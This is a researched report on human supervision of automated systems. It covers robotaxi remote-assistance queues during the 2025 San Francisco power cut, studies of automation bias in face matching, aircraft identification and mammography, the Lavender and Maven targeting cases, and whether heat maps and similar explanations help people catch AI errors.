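Requests for help arrive at irregular times, so some machines have to wait even when the operator has enough time for all of them on average. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple formula for one operator when requests arrive at random and vary in length:

average wait = average time per request × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the share of time the operator is busy. As u approaches 1, the divisor approaches zero and the wait grows steeply. The table shows the average wait for one operator and for 70 who share a single queue, if a request takes 30 seconds on average.

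| Share of time busy | One operator | 70 operators |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 75 seconds | Less than 0.1 seconds |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes | 1 second |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 99% | 50 minutes | 39 seconds |

The large centre does much better because one of its 70 operators is nearly always about to become free. It could keep them busy 95% of the time and still answer within seconds, but Cummings and Guerlain's results suggest that operators who are that busy would make more mistakes.

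These waits apply only when requests are independent, such as when one car meets a badly parked van and another meets a closed lane. A storm, a power cut or a faulty software update can make hundreds of cars request help within minutes. A shared queue then helps little, because all the operators are busy at once.

### An illustrative robotaxi fleet

Companies do not disclose how often their vehicles request help, so the request rate and answering time in this example are invented. Suppose a fleet of 3,000 cars has 70 remote agents who answer its requests, and each request takes 30 seconds. The agents can answer 140 requests a minute. If each car sends one request every 30 minutes, 100 arrive per minute. The agents are then busy 71% of the time, and hardly any car waits.

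If requests rise by half, to 150 per minute, the backlog at first grows by 10 a minute. The growth slows because waiting cars send no further requests, and the backlog levels off at about 200 cars, each waiting about a minute and a half. Fan-out, the number of cars each agent can handle, falls from 60 to 40, which is below the fleet's 43 cars per agent.

A problem in a single city could cause a much larger backlog. Suppose 800 of the cars are in a city that loses power, and each starts sending a request every five minutes. Those cars alone produce 160 requests a minute, more than all 70 agents can answer. The other 2,200 cars add another 73 a minute. Unless the company prioritizes some requests, cars in cities with working traffic lights also have to wait.

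### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune. Traffic lights began to fail at about noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. But sometimes a car sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

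Waymo (2026) described what followed in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. For the first few hours, the cars had no notable trouble with the unlit traffic lights. At about 3 pm, Waymo started bringing some cars back to its depots because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm, the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal and agents took longer to respond. Some cars stood still at junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. At about 5.55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park its cars or call them back.

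Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars.

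The total is an uncertain measure of the backlog. Waymo points out that it may include cars held up by ordinary congestion or other drivers, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed the agent's help. The total also leaves out waits of less than two minutes, which can still block a busy junction. Waymo at first declined to give the number, as Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number three weeks later.

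SFCTA reports that at least three cars obstructed emergency crews. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters called to two fires, one of them at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and in one case waited 53 minutes for an answer. Waymo told city officials that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed the hotline.

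Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sent so many requests in a short period that a backlog formed. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called this an "operational management failure" in an interview with Fortune. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble. By Waymo's own timeline, it suspended the service about 55 minutes after requests surged.

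A shortage of agents may not have been the only cause. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow beyond what the shortage alone would cause. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have needed to free particular cars first. Smith also considered whether the cars had lost contact with the agents or had rejected their advice. The power cut knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The high proportion of cars that eventually drove on fits Waymo's explanation, but connection problems could still have added to the delay.

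Waymo has since set up an internal alert that sounds when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. It can also mark a whole area as without power, and cars with that information send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March, the company's Chinmay Jain said that cars told about a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, as Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo also said at the hearing that it now had a way to prioritize problems and had given its hotline staff more training.

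Marking the area lengthens the cars' neglect time, so the same agents can support more of them. It also removes a human check when traffic is most disorderly. Waymo describes the check as a precaution from its early deployment. Whether dropping it makes junctions more dangerous depends on how often agents told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone. A warning about dark traffic lights also wouldn't help much after an earthquake, when fallen masonry might block hundreds of cars in different ways.

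### What the number of cars per agent leaves out

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per agent. Half of the agents are in Arizona and Michigan and half are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. The 70 include a US team that handles collisions and works with emergency services, so fewer than 70 may be free for routine requests. The ratio may also have changed, since Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026) put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 cars by October.

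Waymo's figures imply an upper limit on how much help its cars can receive. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes of work a week, and the cars provide more than 400,000 rides in that time. Agents working without pause could therefore spend at most about 1.8 minutes on each ride. This is an average, so it doesn't show how much help is available on an evening when many cars in one city need it at once.

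A lower ratio of cars to agents is not necessarily safer. In the illustrative fleet, an agent with 43 cars was busy 71% of the time. An agent with only 10 cars would be overwhelmed if each car sent a 30-second request every four minutes, because they would create 75 seconds of work per minute. Waymo's agents do not watch the cars continuously, so giving each agent fewer cars would shorten the queue but would not help agents catch errors that the cars did not detect.

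A car's behavior while it waits matters at least as much. A 10-minute delay is mainly an inconvenience to the passenger if the car can pull over by itself, but it can hold up an ambulance if the car stops in a traffic lane. Smith argues that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, may belong in a lower category of automation than Waymo's cars are usually given.

During a hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Pony.ai pulled over using their own emergency systems, according to an operator interviewed by Wong in *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. She then spent several hours checking that each car had stopped safely and calling the passengers. As in San Francisco, many cars needed attention at once, but these could get out of the way without waiting for her. The account comes from a single employee and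 does not include the number of cars or how long their passengers waited.

A company cannot quickly add staff during such a surge either. New operators at Pony.ai have about a month of training and then usually work under one-to-one supervision for six months. Operators also deal with passengers who are frightened, have left something behind or have not fastened their seat belts. This work has filled more of their time as the cars have become better at getting round obstacles, so a car that rarely needs driving advice can still take up much of an operator's day.

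### Staffing ratios in China and elsewhere

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) call for at least one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis. Only fully autonomous taxis in designated areas can use remote officers instead of onboard ones, and they need the city government's approval. Less automated taxis must have a safety officer on board.

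The ratios of one person for three cars and one for 43 are not directly comparable because the jobs differ. The Chinese officers must be able to take control of a car in an emergency. In notes to a draft industry standard, the China Academy of Transportation Sciences (2025) also expects them to monitor the cars and their surroundings during normal driving. Their job is closer to that of the camera operators described earlier, whereas Waymo's agents deal with a queue.

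The American rules for small drones, adopted in 2016, are stricter still, allowing a pilot only one aircraft at a time unless the regulator grants a waiver. Wong reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimates there are now six robotaxis per remote worker and expects 26 by 2035. Waymo's figure of 43 may be higher partly because it counts only the workers on duty at one time. Keeping 70 people on duty day and night takes roughly 300 employees working 40 hours a week, which would give Waymo about 10 cars per employee.

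On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis operated by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped at the same time in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Even China's ratio of one officer for every three cars would not have been enough, because each officer would have had three stranded cars to deal with at once. Reuters (2026) reported the next day that the police blamed a "system failure" and that the investigation was continuing. If such a failure also disables the remote controls, extra operators can reassure the passengers but cannot move the cars.

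After the San Francisco power cut, Cummings called for regulation of how robotaxi companies use remote operation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A regulator could judge a company's staffing better by the longest waits in its busiest hour than by its number of cars per agent. It could also require a drill in which several hundred cars request help within a few minutes. SFCTA reports that at the March hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

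## Why people accept wrong outputs

An operator who answers every request promptly can still approve a wrong output. To catch the error, they have to compare the output with something else, such as the raw picture, a second source or their own judgement. People often check less once a machine has given its answer, which can lead to automation bias.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output, for example by stopping a passer-by whom the software has misidentified. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when an airport screener misses a knife in a bag that the software didn't flag.

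Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students do a simulated flight task, some with gauges and a computer aid that was usually right, and others with only the gauges. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while those without it noticed 97%. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students usually followed it, even though the gauges contradicted it and they knew the gauges were always right.

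Omission errors are harder to study in the workplace because they leave no record. The two errors also need different remedies. A pause before approving an alert may prevent a commission error, but it doesn't help when the system fails to flag a target.

### Four proposed causes

The simplest explanation is that relying on the machine saves effort. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, cite an experiment in which people searched medical X-rays less thoroughly when they were short of time and had an automated aid. Relying on the aid does no harm while it is right, but it removes the independent check that would reveal an error.

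People also come to trust a machine after a run of correct outputs. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An accurate machine's errors are therefore harder to catch both because they are rare and because people trust the machine.

A third possible cause is that people who share responsibility for a decision with a machine or other reviewers assume the others have checked it. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that students made fewer automation errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In a related experiment, two-person crews made about as many errors as people working alone. The second person did not act as an independent check, though this could be because both trusted the aid rather than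 each other.

Anchoring is the influence of a first answer on later judgement, whoever gave that answer. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 376 volunteers rated how similar two faces were. Some first saw an earlier decision about whether the faces matched, attributed to either a computer or a person. The decision influenced their ratings by a similar amount in both cases. If the effect came mainly from greater trust in machines than in people, the computer's decision should have had more influence.

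### Comparing two faces

Comparing two strangers' faces, as officers do after a facial recognition alert, is difficult even without a misleading match from the system. According to Hua and colleagues, the average person gets 20% to 30% of standard laboratory comparisons wrong.

Professional experience does not necessarily make people better at spotting a wrong match. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports a test in which Australian passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. In a second test, they did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was unrelated to how long they had worked or trained.

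*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* describes a task in which software searches a database of passport photographs and a person checks its list of possible matches. Officers who checked an average of 60 such lists a day made mistakes on about half of them, no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who have much more training, beat both groups by 20 percentage points. One possible reason for the officers' poor results is that they practice without feedback, since an officer who accepts an impostor may never find out.

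A machine's answer can raise or lower people's accuracy when they compare faces. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, on-screen labels gave the right answer for 60% of the pairs and the wrong answer for 20%, and marked the rest as unresolved. Participants were more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong, even when they were told to ignore the labels. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that the software's decisions influenced people more when masks made the faces harder to compare.

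Time pressure also makes the task harder. Hua and colleagues showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces, each for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After each pair disappeared, participants gave a first answer, saw the result from a simulated recognition system, and gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. It made two errors in each set of 26 pairs.

| Viewing time | First answers correct | Final answers correct | Relative fall in accuracy when the system was wrong |
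|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 31% |

The system helped most at two seconds, when people had the least information of their own. In the last column, people with less time also seem more likely to accept its errors, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only two errors per set, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier version with easier faces showed a similar overall pattern, also without significant results.

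Participants had trouble telling the system's errors from its correct verdicts. The published results imply that those who were right at first gave up their answer roughly two times in five when the system wrongly contradicted them. Those who were wrong at first accepted its correction only about half the time. Participants averaged 78.9% overall, but would have scored 92.3% by copying the system on every pair.

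Face recognition software can still help people find impostors. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that the software helped people notice pairs of faces that belonged to different people when such pairs were rare and therefore easy to miss.

### When following the machine is reasonable

Not every accepted error is evidence of bias. If a person and a machine disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. When their mistakes are independent, the chance that it is the machine is

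P(machine right) = m(1 − h) ÷ [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, the system was 92.3% accurate and participants averaged 65.3%. If their errors were independent, the system would be right in about 86% of disagreements. Even when participants said they were "definitely" sure, their first answers were right only 73.9% of the time, so the system would still be right in 81% of disagreements. Hard pairs may confuse both the system and the person, which would change these figures, but a participant with no other information did well to follow the system, even though this meant occasionally accepting an error.

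Supervision helps when the person knows something the machine does not, so a supervisor who always follows the machine adds nothing. For example, an officer may know that the wanted man is already in custody, which outweighs any similarity score. Accepting the match anyway is a clear case of automation bias.

As with an alert threshold, the right choice also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A 14% chance that the machine is wrong may be acceptable if the next step is to ask for another document, but not if it is to fire a missile. Checking also takes time. If one output in 1,000 is wrong and a one-minute check catches half of the errors, an operator has to check for about 33 hours to catch one. That much checking is justified for choosing air strike targets but not for sorting holiday photographs.

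### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Researchers do not always separate sensible reliance from bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's from the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the suggestion was right.

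Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving a suggestion. For AI suggestions, the estimated rate was 19% among people least familiar with AI, 29% among those moderately familiar and 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn suggest the rate was highest in the middle group because people who know a little about AI overestimate it, while those who know more also recognise its limits.

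These percentages measure how often people changed their minds, whether for better or worse. The participants also had little reason to trust their own judgment, because they got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, and guessing would give 50%. They therefore had little to lose by taking advice, especially from a system described as extensively tested.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. To isolate bias, they looked at easier rounds in which the answer was visible but the AI suggestion was wrong. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and AI background, they estimated that the cadets adopted the wrong answer in 8.3% of these rounds and the comparison group in 18.2%. They also report lower figures,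 3.9% and 9.0%, which are shares of a larger set of rounds that includes correct suggestions.

What the cadets knew about the adviser also affected them more. They changed 8.5% of their answers when it had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, whereas the public's rate was nearly the same in both cases. Military training may explain this, but people were not assigned to West Point at random, so other differences between the groups could also explain it. The cadets took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar, and were much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice. Their answers in a desk exercise are also weak evidence of how they would decide in combat.

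Both groups reportedly rejected correct suggestions in about 45% of rounds, but that figure probably overstates their distrust. The number of rounds counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include people who were already right and kept their answer.

Distrusting an automated system can be as harmful as relying on it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

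### Mammograms with planted errors

Experts are better placed than the public to notice a wrong output, but they can follow one too. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. For each image, they saw a rating they believed came from a new AI system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first 10 ratings were all correct, to establish trust. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

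| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares ratings made with wrong suggestions to ratings made with right ones, not to unaided ratings, so part of each gap may come from right suggestions improving the radiologists' answers.

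*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), both with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers gave it in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. With so few readers, this does not prove that experts are immune to automation bias, and Dratsch's results suggest that they are not.

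Ordinary mistakes can also be counted as automation bias if a study doesn't compare people's answers with and without the automated system. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with trainees in breast imaging, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. Some trainees might have made the same mistake without the AI.

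### The Swedish mammography trial

A large trial in Sweden found that AI improved breast screening, although these experiments might suggest it would make screening worse. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group.

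| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

These rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, with no increase in the rate of false alarms. The difference in the number of cancers found between one screening and the next could be due to chance. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse on that measure. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload.

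Unlike the software in the reader experiments, the Swedish software did more than suggest an answer. It assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas. The hospitals could therefore concentrate radiologists' attention on the scans most likely to show cancer.

Whether a system's suggestions help people also depends on how often the suggestions are wrong. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong so that they would have enough errors to study. At that rate, their inexperienced readers would average about 62% correct. If only 5% of the suggestions were wrong and the readers relied on them just as much, they would average about 77%. Suppose these readers would get 70% right without suggestions. The system with the 30% error rate would then lower their accuracy and the one with the 5% rate would raise it, although the readers would be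 equally likely to follow any particular error.

Test sets also contain far more disease than ordinary screening does. In the Swedish trial, fewer than one woman in 100 had a cancer found at screening or before the next screening. In the experiment reported in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half of the mammograms showed cancer. How common targets are affects how readily people report them, so error rates from such experiments do not carry over directly to a clinic.

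The trial does not rule out automation bias among the radiologists, because nobody planted errors to measure how often they followed the software to a wrong conclusion. Screening still missed about a fifth of the cancers in the AI group. In some of those cases, a low score from the software may have led a radiologist to look less carefully, and in others the cancer may not have been visible.

### Lavender and the 20 seconds

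Military officers who review proposed targets face a similar task, with far worse consequences if they approve an error. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine (Abraham, 2024), six Israeli intelligence officers described a system of that name, which they said had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The officers believed the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

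At 20 seconds per target, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour. If 10% were wrong, that would be 18 errors an hour. Checking only that the target was a man would catch very few of them, because a man with no link to a militant group would still pass. More time would have helped only if officers had used it to examine the intelligence behind the machine's choice, which Abraham reports the army did not require in the early stages of the war.

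The Israeli army (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the *Guardian*. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. Its rules require analysts to examine each target independently, but the statement does not say how long they spent doing so, and the existence of the rule does not establish that they followed it.

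Outside observers have reached different conclusions. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Kahn and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, think the claim that officers had only seconds to decide is probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept.

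The 20-second figure rests on very little public evidence. The original report attributes it to a single source, though +972 later attributed it to "intelligence officers" in *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully check such claims without access to the army's systems.

### Maven and the school in Minab

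The United States uses software called Maven Smart System to find targets and plan strikes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the system combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other sources on one map. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in live video, and human analysts are responsible for checking the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the available weapons and order the strike from the same screen.

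Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer, because many people worked in parallel and could have reviewed some targets long before the war. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but it offers no error rates to support this.

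On the first day, US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the dead included at least 123 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

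The main accounts agree that the US military relied on outdated information. The school stood on the site of a Revolutionary Guard compound. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials say the compound was probably on a target list the military had compiled over decades. Newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, and an ordinary internet search could have revealed the school. A reviewer who looked only at the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

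The accounts differ on AI's role. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts and argued that the military mainly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones already on a list. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review named overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with staff cuts and old imagery. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

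Both accounts could be partly right. If Maven drew on the old target list, it could have repeated the analysts' mistake as a new recommendation. Reviewers might then have mistaken the list and the recommendation for two independent sources.

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, the military may still have relied too much on AI, since a person who approves a machine's wrong recommendation has also made the final decision.

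Several facts that would settle the question are not public, including what Maven displayed about the site, how long the reviewers had, and whether anyone compared the old images with recent ones. The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not published them by late October.

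### Judging before seeing the output

People can check a machine's judgement more independently if they record their own before they see it. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who examined X-rays with AI help. Those who had to give a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and they took no longer over the task. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

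Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making 199 participants think before accepting AI advice about food, including asking for their own answer first. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing an explanation with the AI's answer did. Participants gave lower ratings to the designs that helped them most, so an employer who relied on users' ratings to choose a system might reject the safer one.

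Everyone in the experiment by Hua and colleagues recorded an answer before seeing the system's, yet many gave up a correct answer when the system contradicted it. They could not look at the faces again, which may have made it harder to defend their choice. A workplace system could show the pictures again whenever the person and the machine disagree, or send the case to a second person who has seen neither answer.

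If people record their own answer before seeing the machine's, a formula can also combine the two, instead of the person deciding how much weight to give the machine. Hua and colleagues cite face-matching research in which statistically combining independent human and machine decisions produced better results than either alone. This works because people and machines tend to make different mistakes. Once people have seen the machine's answer, theirs is no longer independent and much of the benefit disappears.

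Police using live facial recognition would find it harder to have officers compare faces without knowing the software's verdict, because an officer who receives an alert already knows that the software considers the two faces a match. They could hide the verdict by mixing in pairs that the software had rejected, but the extra comparisons would take time while the person walked away. A driver with two seconds to react cannot take any such step.

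Training can address learned trust more directly. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who were only warned that it could fail. But even the first group did not check everything they needed to verify its diagnoses.

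## Judging a system whose reasoning cannot be inspected

Seeing an aid fail makes people more careful in general, but it doesn't show them which of its later outputs are wrong. Developers have therefore tried to show operators how a machine reached a particular answer. This is difficult with neural networks, the kind of software used for most automated image analysis.

### From pixels to a score

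A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. Training adjusts the numbers used in them, called weights, until the outputs match known examples. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes a network that checks chest X-rays for 14 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. It turns a 320 × 320 pixel image into 1,024 grids of 100 numbers each and averages each grid. To score each finding, it multiplies the averages by learned weights and adds the results.

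An engineer can print all of these numbers, but the printout contains no reason that a radiologist could check, because nobody chose what each grid responds to and one grid may respond to several unrelated patterns. The network may also rely on a shortcut. X-ray models often do worse at a new hospital, partly because they have learned features of a particular site or scanner instead of signs of disease.

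Operators get substitutes for the reasoning they cannot inspect, such as heat maps, similar past cases, written reasons and confidence scores. A substitute is useful if it helps them reject wrong outputs and accept correct ones. If it leads them to accept more of both, it makes the system more persuasive without helping them judge its outputs.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of a picture that influenced the output most. In a common method called Grad-CAM, software weights each of the network's final grids by its effect on the score, adds the grids together and keeps the positive values. For a network like the one above, the full map (before the software drops the negative values) obeys a simple rule:

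sum of map values = n × (z − b)

Here n is the number of positions in the map, z is the score for the finding and b is a constant. The map therefore shows how the score is distributed over the picture. When misleading evidence produces a high score, the map highlights the same evidence, so it is not an independent check on the score.

Some heat maps barely depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same maps with random weights. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. Ordinary Grad-CAM passed the test because its maps changed when the weights did.

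*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the test's result depends on the task. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed too. Neither version of the test shows whether a map helps an operator, because neither involves people judging incorrect outputs.

Heat maps can help developers find shortcuts. In an exercise in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned to rely on a small marker in the corner of its training pictures. It classified 98% of test pictures correctly with the marker and 63% without it. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM heat map fell on that corner in every marked picture and in 92% of the unmarked ones. But the developer had planted the marker and knew where to look, whereas an operator judging one unfamiliar picture does not.

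Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps reveal individual errors. They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and tested them on new patients there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were wrong. If a network relies on signs of disease, its map should concentrate on the chest, but the maps for wrong findings were usually as concentrated there as the maps for correct ones.

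One way to score an error detector is to measure how often it ranks a correct finding above a wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The networks' confidence scored 61% to 69%. Adding the heat map measure to a confidence-based detector raised its score by at most about one percentage point, and lowered it for one network in Hanoi. A radiologist might notice something in a map that this measure misses, but the study had no human readers.

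### What people do with explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four explanation methods by showing people a photograph of a bird, a network's prediction and an explanation, and asking whether the prediction was right. The study hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanation. Two methods produced heat maps, and the other two matched parts of the photograph to pieces of earlier photographs, much as a system might show an operator similar past cases.

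| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map (Grad-CAM) | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Heat map (BagNet) | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| Similar cases (ProtoPNet) | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| Similar cases (ProtoTree) | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. In another test, they had to pick the correct prediction from four, each with its own Grad-CAM heat map. They succeeded 71% of the time when the network had identified the bird correctly and 26% when it had not, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

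Showing people similar cases helps only if the network's measure of similarity matches theirs. For ProtoTree, people's similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the network's (0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement). *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the numerical scores these methods use and asked people for overly fine ratings of vague concepts. Fuller explanations might have worked better, but early participants found ProtoTree's full explanations overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues simplified them. A busy operator could also find the full version overwhelming.

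HIVE had no group without explanations, so it could not show whether explanations made people more trusting. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2020) made that comparison with text instead of images. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school entrance exam. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words.

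Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy therefore improved when the AI was right, but it fell when the AI was wrong about the beer reviews and exam questions. Overall, explanations were no better than showing the AI's confidence alone. For the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy even when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, which may have protected them from being misled.

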